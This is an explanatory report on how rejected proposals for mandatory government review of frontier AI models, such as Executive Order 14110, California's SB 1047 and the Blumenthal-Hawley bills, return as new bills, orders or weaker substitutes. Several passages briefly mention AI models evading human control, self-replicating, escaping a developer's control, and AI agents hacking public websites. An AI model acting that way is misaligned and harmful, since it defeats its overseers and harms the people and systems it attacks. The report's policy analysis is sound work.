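# How rejected proposals for mandatory review of AI models come back

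## What review before release means, and what counts as rejection and return

Mandatory review of AI models means that the law requires a company to let a government or a government-appointed body examine a new model before release. Proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a handful of companies can afford to build. The idea comes from older fields. Drug companies in the United States have to run clinical trials under the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Hatheway (2026) pointed out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that AI has no equivalent safeguard.

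Supporters distrust companies' judgement of their own products. "No industry gets to police itself," said the Democratic congresswoman Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which announced a bill she was drafting with two colleagues. Opponents fear that delay would make a country lose its lead. President Trump objects to measures that might slow AI companies, because he thinks the United States needs them to compete abroad, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

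Since 2023, several governments have rejected proposals for binding AI rules or let them lapse, and some of those proposals have reappeared in another form. It is hard to judge whether a proposal has come back, because politicians and journalists use "vetting", "testing", "auditing" and "licensing" loosely for duties with very different requirements.

### The scale of duties

The lightest duty that legislators commonly propose is to publish a safety plan. The developer explains on its website how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it does when it finds them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, contained a similar duty. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft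 with the state laws, notes that a developer could publish its report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" deployment. The public could therefore be using the model before any official has read the report.

A duty to notify requires a developer to tell the government certain facts, such as that it is training a model above a given size or what its safety tests found. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 put such a duty on developers of the largest models. This kind of duty gives officials information about the model but not the model itself.

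Under voluntary access, the government gets the model if the company agrees. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, handles this. By May 2026, Hatheway reports, it had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a broader framework under which developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Whether voluntary access ranks above notification is debatable, because a company can decline to give access but cannot decline to follow a reporting law. Ranking access higher makes sense if what matters is how close the government gets to the model.

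Under mandatory testing, the developer cannot decline to be tested, and bills that require it differ mostly in what the tester may do afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework centred on a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The paper concludes that such a requirement constrains developers only in proportion to the agency's staff and tools.

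Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a stricter bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, would have 30 days to examine a model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

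Under a licensing law, release is unlawful until the government approves it, so a developer would have to keep waiting if the government were late, whereas Gottheimer's bill would let the developer deploy if the NSA missed its deadline. The clearest recent example of licensing is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as a full licensing regime with approval required before release. Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further and license the company as well as the model. Her framework would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and get a fresh approval every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

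Some powers do not fit on this scale. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident, whether or not anyone had examined the system beforehand. Many bills also combine several duties. It makes sense to place such a bill by the heaviest duty it imposes before release and to note any emergency powers separately.

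### Four questions that identify a proposal

Bills have long titles and change names often. Four questions get at what a bill would do:

1. Who must submit?
2. When?
3. To whom?
4. What happens if the model fails?

Legislators usually use thresholds of computing power, revenue or spending to decide who must submit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A "large" developer is one that, over 36 months, had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development; for a "very large" developer the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The bill lets the responsible official raise these thresholds by regulation but gives no power to lower them, so its coverage could shrink without another vote in Congress.

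Review can be tied to events other than public release. Trump's June order counts back from when a developer shares a model with trusted partners, which can come well before the public sees it. Gottheimer's bill would require review before first release and again before deployment after a substantial modification. Hashim and colleagues report that the House's SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs is drafting with Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators test models before a company deploys them, even internally. That matters because a company may use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it.

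The recipient may be the public, a civilian agency, an intelligence agency or a private auditor with a government licence. Gottheimer argues for the government, saying that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it.

Proposals differ most on what happens after a model fails a test. Under the most lenient, a bad result has no legal consequence. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a middle position, a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. Under that bill, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast,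 would let the Commerce Secretary block a release directly.

### Rejection, return and substitute

A rejection is any decision or lapse that stops a proposal: a veto, a failed bill, an order that a president leaves unsigned or revokes, or a rule that an agency withdraws or a court annuls. Postponing a rule is not a rejection, and neither is a sponsor's revision of a live bill, because the proposal has not been stopped. For example, the European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the AI Act remains in force, according to an April 2026 survey on the legal site Mondaq.

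A return is a later proposal or measure that takes up the main duty of a rejected one. In review before release, the main duty of a developer of frontier models is to submit a model to an official examination before releasing it. Licensing and mandatory testing share that duty, so a licensing bill that reappears without the power to refuse release is still a return, though a reduced one. A weaker substitute addresses the same developers and danger with a lighter duty, such as publication or voluntary access. A proposal or measure that imposes a different kind of duty or deals with a different danger is new.

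A hypothetical case shows how to use the questions to tell these apart. Suppose a country's parliament passes a bill requiring any company that spends more than $100 million on training a model to submit the model to the national testing laboratory 60 days before release. The laboratory could refuse to allow the release. The president vetoes the bill.

A year later parliament requires the same companies to publish safety plans. This is a weaker substitute, since nobody examines the model. The government then invites the companies to lend their models to the laboratory for 60 days, in wording that officials copied almost line for line from the vetoed bill. This is also a weaker substitute, because "must" has become "may" and the companies no longer have a duty to take part.

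In the third year a legislator introduces a bill requiring companies that spend more than $500 million to give their models to the defence ministry 30 days before release. The ministry may publish its findings but may not block a release. The bill changes the threshold, the recipient and the period set in the vetoed bill, and drops the power to refuse release. It still counts as a return, because the largest developers would again have to submit to an official examination before release. If the legislator had set the threshold at $50 billion, which no existing company meets, the bill would be a substitute in practice, whatever its clauses required. Finally, parliament passes a law that lets people sue the maker of a model that has harmed them. This law is new rather than a return, because it doesn't require developers to submit anything and applies only after the harm.

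In real cases, it is not always clear what the rejected proposal was. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump was due to sign an order on AI on 21 May 2026 but put it off, saying that he disliked "certain aspects" of it. If that draft is the rejected proposal, the order of 2 June is a return. Both texts provided for voluntary access, and the period fell from 90 days to 30, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", which would have meant licensing. Both texts ruled out licensing, so neither can count as a return of that idea.

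Different proposals can also share a name. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act is separate from the House bill of that name. Warner's would set up a testing process under the government's standards institute, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### How a proposal becomes law in the United States, or fails to

Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives (435 seats) and the Senate (100), and both must pass the same text. Members often publish a framework or "discussion draft" first to collect reactions. Only an introduced bill has legal standing. It goes to a committee, and most bills never get further.

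A Congress lasts two years. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and the sponsor has to reintroduce it under a new number. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, when all the bills described above will lapse unless they have passed. Lapsing is by far the most common way for an American bill to die, and the least informative, because often nobody has voted against the bill.

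Under the Senate's filibuster, most bills need 60 votes to end debate and reach a final vote. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, so they will need at least four Republicans. Certain budget bills need only a simple majority. Sponsors also try to get past the filibuster by attaching their texts to legislation that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill.

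Congress can override a president's veto with two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who favours strong AI rules, says an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes. He thinks an override would be "pretty hard" because sponsors might have to weaken the bill until it was of little use.

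Presidents can act without Congress by issuing executive orders, which instruct federal agencies. An order can impose a duty on private companies only if a statute supports it. The reporting requirement in Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. A later president can also revoke an order at will, and Trump revoked Biden's on his first day back in office.

A review law can pass some time before any model is reviewed. Statutes usually leave the detail to agency rules. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final text, which companies may challenge in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues regard as the Act's biggest problem.

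The fifty states make their own laws, and each governor can veto a bill. A bill's sponsor can also withdraw it and try again, as Utah legislator Doug Fiefia intends to do with his AI safety bill, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Federal law can limit what states may do by displacing their laws, which is called preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place, or a ceiling, which removes them.

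The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have displaced state laws on the development of frontier models for three years. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that those laws include any conditions a state sets on release. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would as introduced have stopped states from adding "new substantive obligations" in several areas. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since proposed to override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Preemption can also be traded for stricter review. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would both let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

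### The main proposals, June 2022 to December 2026

| Date of proposal | Proposal | Fate | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Canada: Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27 | Lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended | Voluntary codes and guidance for particular sectors |
| September 2023 | US: licensing framework of Senators Blumenthal and Hawley | Never became law | The same senators' bill for mandatory evaluation, September 2025 |
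| October 2023 | US: Biden's Executive Order 14110, with a duty to report training and test results | Trump revoked it, 20 January 2025 | Voluntary testing agreements with CAISI; order of 2 June 2026 |
| February 2024 | California: SB 1047, with safety protocols, audits and a shutdown capability | Governor Newsom vetoed it, 29 September 2024 | SB 53, September 2025: published safety frameworks and incident reports |
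| July 2024 | United Kingdom: promise of binding rules for the most powerful models | No bill as of March 2026 | Testing by a state institute without statutory powers |
| September 2024 | Australia: mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | Government set them aside, December 2025 | Reliance on existing law; a new AI Safety Institute |
| May 2025 | US: ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Senate struck it out, 99 to 1, July 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws, December 2025; three-year preemption in the draft of June 2026 |
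| May 2026 | US: draft executive order, voluntary access for up to 90 days | Trump put off signing, 21 May | Order of 2 June, up to 30 days |
| 4 June 2026 | US: Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Sponsors took its core into a new bill | FRONTIER Act |
| 23 July 2026 | US: FRONTIER Act, with published frameworks, yearly audits and emergency orders | Pending | Trahan's revision, without her Republican co-author |
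| 23 July 2026 | US: AI Kill Switch Act | Pending in committee | Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, seeks passage before January |
| September 2026 | US: Senate negotiators' draft with a power to block models | Under negotiation when reported | None known |
| September 2026 | US: White House accord with six technology companies | Signed; voluntary | Deadline of 31 December for hiring outside safety auditors |
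| 1 October 2026 | US: Jayapal's National AI Charter Act (framework) | Not introduced as of late November | None known |
| 10 November 2026 | US: American AI Security Act, with mandatory NSA review | Pending in committee | None known |
| 19 November 2026 | US: House SAFE AI Act (outline) | Not yet introduced | Discussion draft, early December |
| 3 December 2026 | US: MONITOR Act, with licensing | Pending | None known |

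## Find out how the proposal was rejected

After most kinds of rejection in American law, a proposal can be reintroduced immediately. The kinds differ mainly in who has to act to revive the proposal, how many people have to agree and how much of the work has to be redone. There is a legal barrier only if Congress has disapproved an agency's rule, a court has held that the agency had no power to issue it, or federal law has displaced a state's. Press reports tend to call every kind of rejection a defeat, so it helps to find out exactly what happened before estimating whether a proposal will return.

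### Bills, vetoes and objections

When a bill lapses at the end of a Congress, any member can reintroduce the same text in the next one. The sponsor has to sign up cosponsors again, and the bill goes back to committee. The committee's chair is usually the main obstacle, because chairs decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. A new majority brings new chairs, so a bill that stalled in one Congress may get a hearing in the next. House members can also force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures. This seldom works, because some members of the majority have to sign against their leaders' wishes.

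A veto doesn't prevent a proposal from coming back either. If the legislature lacks the votes to override it, the sponsor can send the same bill to the same president or governor a year later, although there is little point unless something has changed. California's legislature has not overridden a governor's veto in more than four decades. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, its supporters wrote a bill that he would sign instead of waiting for another governor.

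A veto is more informative than a lapse because the executive normally publishes reasons for it. Sometimes the executive gives reasons before any veto. In September 2026, Trump said that existing powers were adequate for regulating technology companies. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took this as a hint that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI.

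An objection to unanimous consent is the easiest rejection to reverse. The Senate can pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote if no senator objects. After an objection, the sponsor can ask again the next day or take the bill through committee. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent in September 2026 for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies would control. An objection reveals one senator's position, though objectors sometimes act for colleagues who would rather not vote on the record.

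### Orders and agency rules

An unsigned executive order has no legal force, and the president can sign it later in any wording, as Trump did with the AI order he had postponed in May 2026. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the signed text bans licensing and preclearance. That ban binds agencies only while the order stands, and Trump or a successor could remove it by signing another order.

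A president can restore a revoked order as easily as revoke it, by issuing a new order with the old text, and Congress has no vote. But the new order can impose duties on companies only if the statute that supported the old one is still in force.

An agency can abandon a proposed rule by formally withdrawing it or by not acting on it, and in either case it can take the rule up again. If years have passed, it will probably need to invite fresh comments, since a court could find that the old evidence no longer supports the rule. The final text must also be a "logical outgrowth" of the draft, meaning that people who read the draft could have foreseen it. An agency that proposed a reporting duty would therefore have to publish a new proposal before it could make testing compulsory.

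When a court strikes down a final rule, the court's reason determines how the rule can come back. If the agency explained the rule badly or skipped a step, it can redo the procedure and adopt much the same rule, but if it lacked the authority, Congress has to grant it. The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, the Supreme Court held in 2000 that it had none, and Congress granted the authority in 2009. In 2025, a federal judge struck down the FDA's rule on laboratory tests because the agency lacked the authority to issue it.

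This danger has grown since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The danger is especially serious for AI review because Congress has passed no law expressly creating it, so an agency would have to rely on an older statute.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 sets the strictest bar on bringing back a rejected rule. Congress can cancel a recent final rule by joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate and the president's signature. The agency may not then issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later statute authorises it. The act doesn't define the phrase, and it restricts court review, so judges have done little to clarify it.

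An agency can issue a new rule after Congress disapproves an earlier one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, did so with a rule making oil, gas and mining companies disclose what they paid to governments. A court annulled the first version in 2013, and Congress disapproved the second in 2017. The SEC adopted a third, with lighter requirements, in December 2020. It had an unusual advantage, because a separate statute still required it to issue some rule on the subject. Disapproval binds only the agency, so Congress can enact the same requirement itself.

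### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. Models with safeguards were not exempt. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences.

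Developers had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done about the findings

Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second had to disclose each cluster's location and total computing power. At that rate, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

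Until the government issued its planned guidance on red-team tests, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already done for four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had not tested for one of these dangers had no result to report for it.

Commerce later explained in the Federal Register (2024) how the Defense Production Act supported the duty. Section 705 of the act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to study whether American industry can support the national defence. Commerce reasoned that military suppliers would build AI models into equipment, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and how well companies guarded them.

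Section 705 also permits inspection of "premises or property", and a determined administration might argue that this covers testing a model. But the section doesn't let the government forbid a release. Like most of the act, it expires unless Congress periodically extends it, so anyone expecting a similar order should check that it is still in force.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through a single entry, section 2(ggg), in Executive Order 14148, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed another order telling officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy.

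Trump's Commerce Department kept the government's AI testing office, the US AI Safety Institute, and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The department had set up the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) soon after Biden's order. The institute signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and its work with companies did not depend on section 705.

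Companies therefore no longer had to report, but the government kept an office that could read such reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble tasks in Biden's order. Trump's version is voluntary, so it is a weaker substitute for the reporting duty.

### The reporting rule of September 2024

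To carry out Biden's order, the Commerce Department sent a compulsory one-off survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after he signed it, to companies it believed were developing or planning covered models. On 11 September 2024 it proposed a rule that would make the reports regular, and gave the public until 11 October to comment. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, considered the proposal expected but significant, since governance researchers regard reporting to trusted officials as a key defence against emerging risks.

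Under the rule, a company would email Commerce every quarter if it had started, or planned to start within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above the power threshold. Commerce would reply with questions on the subjects in Biden's order, and could add others relating to safety, reliability or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to answer follow-up questions. Once it had nothing further to report, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing.

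Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the proposal's thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It noted that the training threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The proposal also narrowed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum speed of the connecting network from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Commerce planned to deal with biological models in a separate survey.

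The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order behind it. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists it as not final in a copy from mid-November 2024. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left in place section 705 and the 2012 order that gives Commerce its powers under the act. It makes little difference whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposal, since an unfinished rule imposes no duties and a later administration could propose it again.

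The rule may have kept its chances of coming back because it failed early. If Commerce had finished it in late 2024, the Congress that met in January 2025 could have disapproved it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a new Congress overturn rules from the last months of the old one. Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House. Disapproval would have legally barred Commerce from issuing anything substantially the same, and a later president would have had to overcome that bar.

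The survey may be a quicker way back, because Commerce got answers from developers without first going through a rulemaking, whereas the proposed rule took more than ten months to reach the comment stage. A president who wanted information about the industry only once could copy the survey. Regular reporting would be easier to challenge in court, because opponents could argue that quarterly reports with no end date are not an industry study. No court has ruled on that argument.

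### The Blumenthal and Hawley proposals

No other pair of senators has proposed federal control of AI as persistently as Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. In June 2023 they introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online services from lawsuits over what their users post. Hawley asked for unanimous consent to pass it that December, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

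In September 2023 the two senators had also published a one-page framework for a licensing law. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, like GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models, test them before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. The body could audit applicants. The framework also called for allowing lawsuits against companies over harm. The senators never turned the licensing plan into a bill, so Congress never voted on it.

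The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, took up part of the plan. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), described this as a duty to submit information before deployment.

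Under the bill, developers would have to take part in the review to release a model, but the result would have no consequences. The bill sets no pass mark, and the department would report the risks it found to the developer but could not refuse release. The bill therefore brings back the 2023 framework without the licence.

The bill also covers fewer models. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly a fifth of the new threshold, so the bill would not cover GPT-4, which the framework gave as an example of a model that needed a licence. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

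The senators left a way for licensing to come back. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on "licensing requirements". The department would also study stronger options, including nationalisation, for use if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

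S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no later action as of June 2026. In September 2026, Cruz was negotiating a separate AI bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, which gave him little reason to advance Hawley's.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried to bypass the committee. In a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote, they argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" after AI agents had hacked into public websites (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November election. If the bill lapses in January, the senators can reintroduce it.

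Hawley has meanwhile returned to liability. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, he argued that AI agents are products and that companies should pay for the damage they cause, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Developers would face civil and criminal liability under the bill if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

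Hawley expects such a law to make companies more careful while training a model. It would not require officials to review the model, so it is a new proposal rather than a return of S. 2938. The same is true of two bills that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, one on the use of personal data and copyrighted works in training and one on chatbots that act as companions to children.

### The attempts to bar state rules

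A state that wants to review models has to consider federal preemption, and the effort to preempt state AI laws has also come back repeatedly after defeat. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill, which was exempt from the filibuster because it was a budget measure. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill amid Republican infighting, according to a press article reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025).

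The vote to remove the moratorium makes opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz had led the push for the moratorium, but he voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Many others who could have accepted some version also saw no reason to keep backing one that was going to lose. The vote didn't prevent a second attempt, and by November House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. Hawley and other Republicans opposed it, and the final bill left it out.

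Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered burdensome, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. It also asked Trump's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The order could not cancel state laws itself, because only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress has given it, can override them. State laws stay in force unless a court blocks them.

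The later versions in Congress would restrict state laws less and add federal requirements for developers. The House draft of June 2026 shortened the moratorium from ten years to three and placed federal duties on developers, though a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate negotiators' draft of September would override only state laws on certain risks of AI models. In return, Reuters reports, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products.

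A time limit matters to a state because a displaced law may become enforceable again when the limit expires. In *In re Rahrer* (1891), the Supreme Court held that Kansas could enforce its ban on alcohol after Congress removed a federal obstacle, without passing the ban again. If Congress displaced state AI laws for three years, a state that had kept its review law on the books could probably enforce it again afterward, unless Congress had written otherwise. A state that had repealed its law would have to pass it again.

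### The easiest route back

The table gives the route that needs the fewest people to agree. It also covers provisions that a chamber removes from a larger bill, as happened to the moratorium.

| Form of rejection | What stands in the way | Easiest route back |
|---|---|---|
| Bill lapsed | No legal bar; often an unwilling committee chair | Reintroduce it in the next Congress, ideally under a new chair |
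| Provision struck from a larger bill | No legal bar | Attach a narrower version to another bill that Congress has to pass |
| Veto | The same president or governor, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override | Meet the published objections, or wait for a successor |
| Objection to unanimous consent | One senator | Ask again, or attach the text to another bill |
| Order left unsigned | The president's own doubts | Revise it and sign |
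| Order revoked | The president in office; duties for companies also need a statute | A later president reissues it |
| Proposed rule never finalised | An unwilling administration; possibly outdated evidence | A later administration proposes it again, or sends a one-off survey if it only wants information |
| Rule annulled for faulty procedure or reasoning | The court's specific objections | The agency repeats the procedure properly |
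| Rule annulled for lack of power | The limits of the existing statute | Congress grants the power |
| Rule disapproved under the Congressional Review Act | A ban on any rule that is "substantially the same" | The agency issues a clearly different rule, or Congress enacts the duty itself |
| State law displaced by preemption | The federal statute | Keep the law on the books until the preemption expires, or regulate what the federal statute leaves to the states |

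## What research says about why and how often rejected proposals return

The form of a rejection shows who would have to act to revive a proposal. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied whether those people are likely to act, mostly using American evidence. They usually look at a government that adopted a policy after ignoring or refusing it for years, and ask what changed. Four of their explanations apply directly to rejected proposals. These overlap but lead to different guesses about when a proposal will return and what will be left of it.

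### Kingdon: a text that waits for its moment

John Kingdon interviewed health and transport specialists in and around the US government in the late 1970s and published his account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely independent processes, which he called streams.

In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem the government should deal with. A worsening statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme can persuade them. In the policy stream, congressional staff, academics, lobbyists and other specialists draft, criticise and recombine solutions, often when there is no crisis to respond to. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from organised interests, and the turnover of presidents, legislators and officials.

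Ideas in the policy stream need time. Kingdon used the phrase "softening up" for the years advocates spend getting a reluctant audience used to an idea through speeches, hearings, papers and bills that have no chance of passing. Most ideas are dropped. Those that last tend to be technically workable and affordable, to fit the values of specialists, and to have some chance with the public and politicians. Mandatory testing of AI models is vulnerable on technical workability because it depends on the testing agency's staff and tools.

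A policy window opens when something shifts in the problem stream or the politics stream. Some windows open on schedule, such as when a law expires and Congress has to renew it. While the window is open, someone has to connect the problem to a proposed text and political support. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They may have only months, because officials soon conclude that they have dealt with the problem or have tried and failed, and because newspapers turn to other stories. A window also closes if nobody has a usable text ready.

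On this account, a rejection often helps a proposal, because each failed bill makes the next one more familiar. The proposal may also return as the answer to a different problem. Advocates of federal money for urban public transport first presented it as a cure for traffic jams, later for air pollution, and in the 1970s as a way to save energy. It is therefore better to track a proposal by the duty it imposes than by its stated reason, which may change every few years.

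Critics complain that an observer can always find an open window once a law has passed. The account is useful for forecasting only if the observer decides beforehand what would count as an open window.

### Baumgartner and Jones: stability, then a lurch

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that most policies barely change for decades and then change a great deal within a few years. They called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term borrowed from the study of fossils.

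During the quiet period, a small group of officials, legislators and companies controls policy on a subject. The group depends on a favourable public picture of the subject, which Baumgartner and Jones call its policy image, and on keeping decisions in a friendly institution, or venue. Critics who lose in that venue try to change the image. If they succeed, officials elsewhere take an interest, and the critics gain a second venue. New hearings then bring more publicity, which draws in more officials, and the old group loses control.

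Civilian nuclear power is their best-known example. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and one joint committee of Congress ran the policy, and most press coverage was favourable. From the late 1960s, critics drew attention to safety and the environment and took their case to courts, state regulators and other committees. By 1977 Congress had abolished both the commission and the joint committee.

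If this is right, a bill's repeated defeats in one committee are weak evidence of its chances elsewhere. Hawley and Blumenthal attempted a change of venue when they took their stalled AI evaluation bill to congressional leaders. Gottheimer and Lawler have tried something closer to a change of image, presenting new models as a matter of national defence by assigning the review to the NSA in their bill.

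### Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith: coalitions that rarely change their minds

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework and set it out at length in *Policy Change and Learning* (1993). An advocacy coalition is a loose alliance of legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists who share beliefs about a subject and work together for a decade or more. Usually one coalition dominates and one or more rivals contest its policy.

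Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith sorted beliefs by how firmly people hold them. The deepest beliefs are about basic values, such as how far to trust markets, and people almost never give them up. Beliefs in the middle level are about the subject as a whole, for example that the government should inspect AI models before release. The shallowest beliefs are about details such as thresholds, deadlines and the choice of agency.

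Coalitions learn from research and experience, but this mostly changes their views on details. The main lines of a policy normally change only when an outside shock, such as an election, a recession or a sharp turn in public opinion, weakens the dominant coalition and its rivals exploit the opening. Sabatier later added other routes to major change, including a stalemate so damaging to both sides that they negotiate.

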